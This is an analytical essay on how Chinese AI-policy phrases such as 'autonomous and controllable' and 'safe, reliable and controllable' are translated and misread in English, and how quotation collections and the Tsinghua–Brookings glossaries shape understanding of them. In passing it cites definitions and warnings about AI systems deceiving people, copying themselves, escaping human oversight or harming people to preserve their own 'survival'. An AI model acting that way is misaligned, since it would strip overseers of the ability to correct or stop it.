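In a paragraph about high-end chips and basic software, Xi calls for 自主可控、协同运行的人工智能基础软硬件系统, basic AI hardware and software that work together and that China controls without depending on others. Three paragraphs later, he asks officials to write laws and ethical rules and set up technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, so that AI will be 安全、可靠、可控. A reader of Chinese can easily tell that the first request is about who makes the technology and the second is about the risks it brings.

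The readout appeared in several English versions. CSET translated it with notes, and CSIS published its translation, *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, beside the Chinese. The China Media Project's *Directing AI*, published in Lingua Sinica, quotes one of the two phrases. The official English report is Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* gives a summary followed by a full translation, and the two differ.

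| Version | 自主可控 | 安全、可靠、可控 | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | "autonomously controllable", followed by the Chinese | "safety, reliability, and controllability" | Someone can control the system unaided |
| CSIS | "autonomous, controllable" | "safety, reliability, and controllability" | Xi wants AI that acts by itself but obeys |
| Lingua Sinica | "self-controlled" | Not quoted | The system controls itself |
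| Xinhua | "independent, controllable" | "safe, reliable and controllable" | Xi wants Chinese technology, and asks for controllable AI twice |
| Geopolitechs, summary | "autonomous" | "safe, reliable, and under control" | AI should act by itself, and someone has it under control |
| Geopolitechs, translation | "independent, controllable" | "safe, reliable, and under effective control" | Someone already controls how AI develops |

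"Self-controlled" would be the worst of these translations if it stood alone, because it suggests a system that controls itself, which is close to what Gao Wen and his colleagues feared. Lingua Sinica prevents this misreading by immediately explaining that Xi was calling for independence from foreign suppliers and platforms. Xinhua gets "independent" right but puts a comma after it, which makes "controllable" read as a separate demand. English readers then have no reason to suspect that "controllable" means something else when it appears again in the passage on risks.

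Something can be "controllable" without being "under control", like a small fire before the firefighters arrive. The translation also makes the old formula sound like "under human control", which translates a different Chinese phrase that does not appear in the April readout. And Geopolitechs applies the formula to "AI development", as the State Council did in 2017, although the 2025 Chinese sentence is about AI itself.

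### "Autonomous and controllable"

When Xi says he wants an "autonomous, controllable" AI system, the autonomy he means is China's, and the machines may be as simple as a chip or a database. A reader of the English could easily think he wants AI agents that act by themselves and that people can stop. American security experts would have a particular reason to read it this way, since Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) defines autonomy as a system's ability to accomplish goals independently or with minimal supervision.

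Chinese companies use the same confusing English. In *Sovereign AI*, the AI developer 01.AI offers governments "autonomous, controllable, continuously evolving sovereign AI infrastructure" and also mentions applications with many agents. A customer might not know whether "autonomous" describes the infrastructure or the country.

Translators had trouble with 自主 long before anyone applied it to AI. China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, lists three English versions of 自主创新, a slogan from China's science policy: "self-directed", "independent" and "indigenous" innovation. Asked at a 2006 conference what the phrase meant, a senior official of the Ministry of Science and Technology replied that none of the translations was accurate and that the best one was simply "innovation". This avoided an argument with foreigners about self-reliance, but it left 自主 untranslated.

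Graham Webster, the editor of DigiChina, generally prefers "independent" or "indigenous". In a note on the April readout, he says the term clearly means independence from troublesome foreign dependence or interference. His explanation is more useful than either adjective, because "independent AI" could also mean AI that ignores its users. MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* also uses "independent and controllable", but it mentions American export controls in the same sentence, so readers are unlikely to misunderstand the term.

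Specialists can also talk past each other when 可控 is translated as "controllability". DigiChina asked several of them to comment on the April session. Kevin Neville, a writer and researcher, listed "controllability" beside "self-reliance" as a response to pressures such as American semiconductor controls, and seems to have had Xi's sentence about chips in mind. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute used the same word for the fear that a superhuman AI might be impossible to control, and argued that this fear would not stop Beijing from developing one. Someone who read both comments in English would have trouble noticing the difference in meaning.

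Even a perfect translation would not fully settle what Xi meant. He gave no examples of the risks he had in mind, so Chinese readers had to guess too. Helen Toner of CSET pointed out in the same forum that the readout does not mention large language models, agents or artificial general intelligence. This counts against reading the formula as a statement about superhuman AI, but it is not decisive, because the formula is general enough to cover almost any system.

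### Changes that exist only in English

Analysts look for policy shifts in small changes of wording, so a translator can accidentally make it look as if policy has changed. DigiChina translated the leaders' formula in 2018 as "secure, reliable, and controllable", while CSET's 2025 translation began with "safety", though the three Chinese adjectives were the same. A reader comparing the two might conclude that the Politburo's concern had moved from national security to AI safety. Webster noted the difference and remarked that a translation of 安全 is "rarely perfect, and varies by context".

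The official English translation of Xi's July 2026 speech in Shanghai also makes it look as if he changed his wording when he didn't. In the bilingual text, Xi repeats 安全、可靠、可控 ("safe, reliable and controllable"), a formula he had used since 2018, but his translators wrote "safe, secure and controllable". Anyone who searched the English text for "safe, reliable and controllable" would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that Xi had dropped the formula.

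The official English translation changes the meaning of a phrase at the start of the same sentence more. In Chinese, Xi says that China gives equal weight to development and security (发展和安全并重). The translation has China laying "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". Xi was describing a balance between two aims, but the translation presents safety and security as the aim and development as the activity it applies to. An English reader would think him more worried about AI, and less interested in growth, than his Chinese words suggest.

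Near the beginning Xi asks four questions about AI, and the second is 当算法参与决策，安全如何保障？ The official translation, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), reads "How to ensure security when algorithm is part of decision making?" The China newsletter Sinocism published its own bilingual text, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026), which the AI model Claude translated and Sinocism edited. That version reads "When algorithms take part in decision-making, how is safety to be guaranteed?"

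If a hospital let an algorithm decide which patients doctors see first, a reader of the official version would probably worry about intruders tampering with the program or stealing records, while a reader of Sinocism's version would worry that the program might send a dying patient to the back of the queue. Xi does not mention intruders or mistakes. "Safety" fits slightly better because his other questions are about living with machines that think, ethics and unequal access to AI. But 安全 covers both worries, and Xi may well have intended both.

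Translations of 失控 can also mislead, even though it has a close English equivalent in "loss of control", which Xi's official translators used in July. Tsinghua CISS quotes TC260's Framework 2.0 in both Chinese and English in its glossary entry on loss of control. In the Chinese sentence, people must guard against risks of losing control (失控风险) that threaten human survival. The English version translates 失控风险 as "uncontrolled risks", which could mean any danger nobody is managing, such as a new disease.

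### Two opposite errors

Some readers take the formula of 2017 and 2018 as an early sign that China's leaders feared runaway AI. In a mild example from DigiChina's forum on the April session, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, wrote that Chinese leaders had mentioned AI safety before, and cited the 2018 formula. That is true if "AI safety" includes national security and legal and ethical problems. But many English readers use the term to mean catastrophic risks, and could easily conclude that the Politburo was already discussing them in 2018. Wagner and Zhou do not claim this. They call it plausible but unconfirmed that such risks were on the agenda even in 2025.

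The Economist made a bolder claim about 安全 in August 2024, calling the Third Plenum's clause on AI safety Xi's clearest signal yet that he took "the doomers' concerns seriously". MIRI quoted the passage in the April 2026 version of its memo on China. The clause's place in the document does suggest concern about a large danger, but a government can want inspectors without fearing superhuman machines. Sheehan, writing the same week, was more cautious.

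When Xi spoke of controllable AI in 2018, the readout placed the phrase beside national security and the interests of the people, which does not support reading it as a reference to loss of control. This error has become easier to make since July 2026, when Xi spoke of controllable AI and loss of control in the same speech.

The opposite error is to treat every later mention of human control as a euphemism for Party control. Clear examples are harder to find, because critics of Chinese policy usually write about "AI safety" in general. In the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), which comes close, Colville concludes from the rules for public chatbots that China's first priority is "control for political ends". *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, published in The Strategist, an Australian think tank's commentary site, likewise argues that Beijing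 defines AI safety in a way that puts the regime's own security first. Both articles are right about censorship, and a reader would go wrong only by applying their conclusion to the sentence that AI must always remain under human control. Colville does not do this, and writes that scientists and policymakers are right to seek dialogue about catastrophic risks.

A simple way to test the political reading is to replace "human" with "Party" and see whether the sentence still makes sense. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that nuclear weapons must always stay under human control (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). Biden would not have agreed to put them under the control of the Chinese Communist Party. The 2021 ethical norms let people refuse AI services, which does nothing to strengthen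 the Party's authority. TC260's warning about human survival is also unlikely to be about censorship.

The political reading contains a good deal of truth, because the people who operate powerful AI systems in China have to answer to the Party. But a lab could obey every order from Beijing and still build a model that it cannot switch off.

### Collections of Chinese statements

Many English readers know Chinese views on AI mainly from collections of quotations. Compilers choose which statements to include and usually leave out the surrounding text, so they can spread either error even when each translation is accurate.

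For *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) began their search with 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence) and used the results to find further terms, such as 生存风险 (existential risk) and 对齐 (alignment). They gave priority to statements by officials and by academics at leading institutions that advise the government. They used existing English translations where they could, and Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated the rest.

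The reported search terms do not include 可控 ("controllable") or 失控 ("out of control"). Leaving out 可控 was sensible, because a search for it would have returned rules for bank servers and digital money, and might have made the 2018 formula look like a worry about superhuman AI. But the chosen terms favour people who already use the vocabulary of Western AI safety research, which Chinese officials seldom do. The search could easily have missed an official who expressed worry about losing control of AI in ordinary Party language.

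The seven examples that Wasil and Durgin give of Chinese views on safety and security fit this suspicion. Four come from scientists, including Fang Binxing, a cybersecurity expert who warned in 2020 that AI might harm people to defend its own "right to survive". The other three come from TC260's 2024 requirements for chatbots. Two are about political or "unhealthy" content. The third is about machines that deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, but TC260 deleted that passage the next year. These examples are weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that policymakers in both countries have acknowledged extreme risks, though China had also signed the Bletchley Declaration.

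In other respects Wasil and Durgin are careful. They present censorship alongside catastrophic risk and call the concern with censorship a noteworthy difference from American debates, so readers are unlikely to think that 安全 has only one meaning. They also describe their method as subjective and not comprehensive. They looked only for statements that acknowledge extreme risks, so their examples can't be used to judge how common such concern is in China.

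In the July 2026 version of its memo, MIRI sets out to compile statements that demonstrate China's desire to coordinate on AI, so it would have left out any statement pointing the other way. It gives no search terms or selection rules. Some of the twelve entries quote Xi, a vice-premier or a ministry, and others quote scholars who cannot commit the government to anything. One scientist, Zeng Yi, appears in four of them. MIRI gives each speaker's position, but the memo's first word is "China", and a hurried reader could take all twelve entries as the country's view.

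MIRI also says that China has signalled its willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017, citing the State Council's plan of that year. The claim is defensible, since the plan did call for international cooperation. But MIRI then turns immediately to Xi's warning about loss of control, and a reader may assume that the State Council had the same danger in mind. A sentence explaining what the 2017 plan meant by "controllable" would have prevented this.

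MIRI's quotation from Xi on loss of control is accurate but omits a clause from the middle of his sentence. In that clause, Xi says officials must judge precisely how far regulation should go (监管治理的尺度越要精准把握), which sounds like a warning against regulating too much as well as too little. MIRI's other long quotation stops just before Xi's complaint about countries that overuse "national security" in AI.

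Even so, the July memo is better than the April one. MIRI removed The Economist's doubtful interpretation of the plenum and led with Xi's own words about loss of control, which are much stronger evidence.

Both collections quote the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative but omit its sentence about keeping AI under human control. Wasil and Durgin quote its passages on cooperation, testing and fairness, and MIRI quotes those on technology for governance and a role for the United Nations. The omitted sentence is the most important one in the document for readers who want to know whether Chinese leaders have spoken about controlling machines. The compilers were evidently looking for signs of willingness to cooperate, and they found many.

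Other collections include short notes that help readers judge the views presented. The newsletter AI Safety in China gathered expert opinions around Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, and told readers that these did not reflect official policy but helped to shape the domestic debate. Logogram explained that it had picked three scientists because they were among the most vocal on safety and had received less attention in the Western media than some others, so its readers know not to take the three as typical.

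### The Tsinghua–Brookings glossaries

Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have brought together American and Chinese experts for unofficial talks on AI and security. By June 2026, they had met 14 times. Early on, both teams realized they needed to know exactly what the other meant by its terms, so they decided to write parallel glossaries.

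Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes how US and Chinese participants set out their own definitions and compared them instead of trying to agree on shared ones. They began with six military terms, such as "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". Comparing separate definitions lets negotiators see where they differ, whereas a vague shared definition can leave each believing that the other agrees with them.

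The American glossary appeared in August 2024. The teams turned to AI risks at a meeting in Munich in February 2025. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that they proposed 20 terms there and that each side defined nine of them. Brookings added nine terms in March 2025 and one more on 20 January 2026. The last term was presumably "loss of control", since Tsinghua CISS released Li Qiang's entry on 失控 the same day.

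Brookings defines loss of control as a situation in which humans are "unable to direct or oversee an AI system", for instance because it deceives them or copies itself. Li's definition also covers a system that merely fails to pursue the goals people intended. The delivery company's agent with the bursting boxes would be out of control under Li's definition but not under Brookings's, since the staff can still cancel its orders. Both definitions would cover the agent that buys from a hidden copy of itself.

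Li's entry also quotes TC260's warning that terrorists might use AI to learn about weapons, a risk the American definition does not cover. If the two governments discuss "loss of control", as the Center for American Progress urged, each should first ask whether the other means AI systems escaping human control, badly made agents, or terrorists' use of AI.

The American glossary, from Brookings, defines "AI controllability" as the ability to understand, regulate and manage a system's decisions and output. Like the Chinese word, the term doesn't specify who is in control, so it would cover both an engineer who stops a dangerous agent and a censor who edits what a chatbot says about Chinese history. The definition has nothing to do with foreign suppliers, so an American who looked up "controllable" to understand the bank rules of 2014 would learn the wrong meaning. Brookings has no entry for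 "independent and controllable" or "secure and controllable", the phrases that cause the most confusion in documents on Chinese industry.

The glossaries have other limits. The experts do not speak for their governments, and Brookings stresses that its definitions are not official. The Chinese team's English also needs checking. In the passage on weapons, the Chinese text is a warning about what could happen if people cannot control the knowledge effectively, but the English reads "Without insufficient management", which means roughly the opposite. Tsinghua CISS prints both languages, so anyone who reads Chinese can find the mistake. Xiao and colleagues list "terminology clarification" among the subjects of the unofficial talks, together with cyber threats and confidence-building. Clarifying terms has probably done more to prevent misunderstanding than a joint declaration about "controllable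 AI" would.

### Cues for telling the meanings apart

Readers who know no Chinese can use four cues to make a good guess at what "controllable" means in a particular sentence. The table shows what each cue looks like for the three meanings most often confused. In documents on factories and power grids, the word can also mean that the plant's operators can adjust or stop a process.

| Cue | Independence from suppliers | Supervision by the authorities | Human control of machines |
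|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring words | Chips, core technology, supply chain, self-reliance | Public opinion, values, ethics, social stability | Loss of control, human survival, self-copying |
| Issuing body | Industry ministry, banking regulator | Cyberspace Administration | Science ministry's ethics committee, foreign ministry |
| Named controller | China, or the buyer of a product | Government or Party | Humanity, people |
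| Remedy demanded | Chinese products, access to source code, reliable deliveries | Laws, registration, filters, content tests | Stop buttons, circuit breakers, tests for dangerous abilities |

The issuing body is the weakest cue to the intended meaning. TC260 has used 可控 or 失控 for all three purposes, sometimes within one document, and Xi has used 可控 in different senses within one speech. If a text names the controller, that is excellent evidence of the meaning, but Chinese officials rarely name one.

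Neighbouring words help more often, though they can mislead. In an essay on national security that AI Safety in China summarised, the author complains that advanced nations maliciously stop latecomers from catching up, and soon afterwards calls for technologies to be "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable". He asks for better risk assessment and prevention, which would not help China obtain chips, but his complaint could lead a reader to think that by "controllable" he means technology that foreigners cannot withhold.

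The best way to tell which meaning of "controllable" officials intend is usually to ask which danger their proposed remedy would reduce. Using Chinese chips would make a bank less dependent on a foreign supplier that might withdraw, but it would not stop an AI model from copying itself. A stop button is meant to let people halt a system, and would not help a bank that had lost its supplier.

In 01.AI's phrase "autonomous, controllable, continuously evolving sovereign AI infrastructure", "controllable" means that the customer does not depend on outsiders. The neighbouring word is "sovereign", the customers are mainly governments, and the company complains about dependence on external platforms, which it proposes to fix by combining local data with local models. English readers might take the phrase as a promise that agents will obey, and "continuously evolving" might even suggest machines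 that improve themselves. The phrase does not describe how a government would stop an agent that misbehaved.

A harder example is Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang's remark at a 2026 summit on digital technology that AI development must remain safe and controllable. He most likely meant that the government should supervise the industry, because he was discussing regulation and applied "controllable" to the development of AI, as the State Council had in 2017. Readers of Digital Watch's *China pushes AI self-reliance while expanding global cooperation* might think he was talking about suppliers, because the article places the remark after a passage on self-reliance and resistance to foreign pressure. Ding may also have been thinking of AI systems getting out of control, but he did not mention human control or ask for any way to stop a system.
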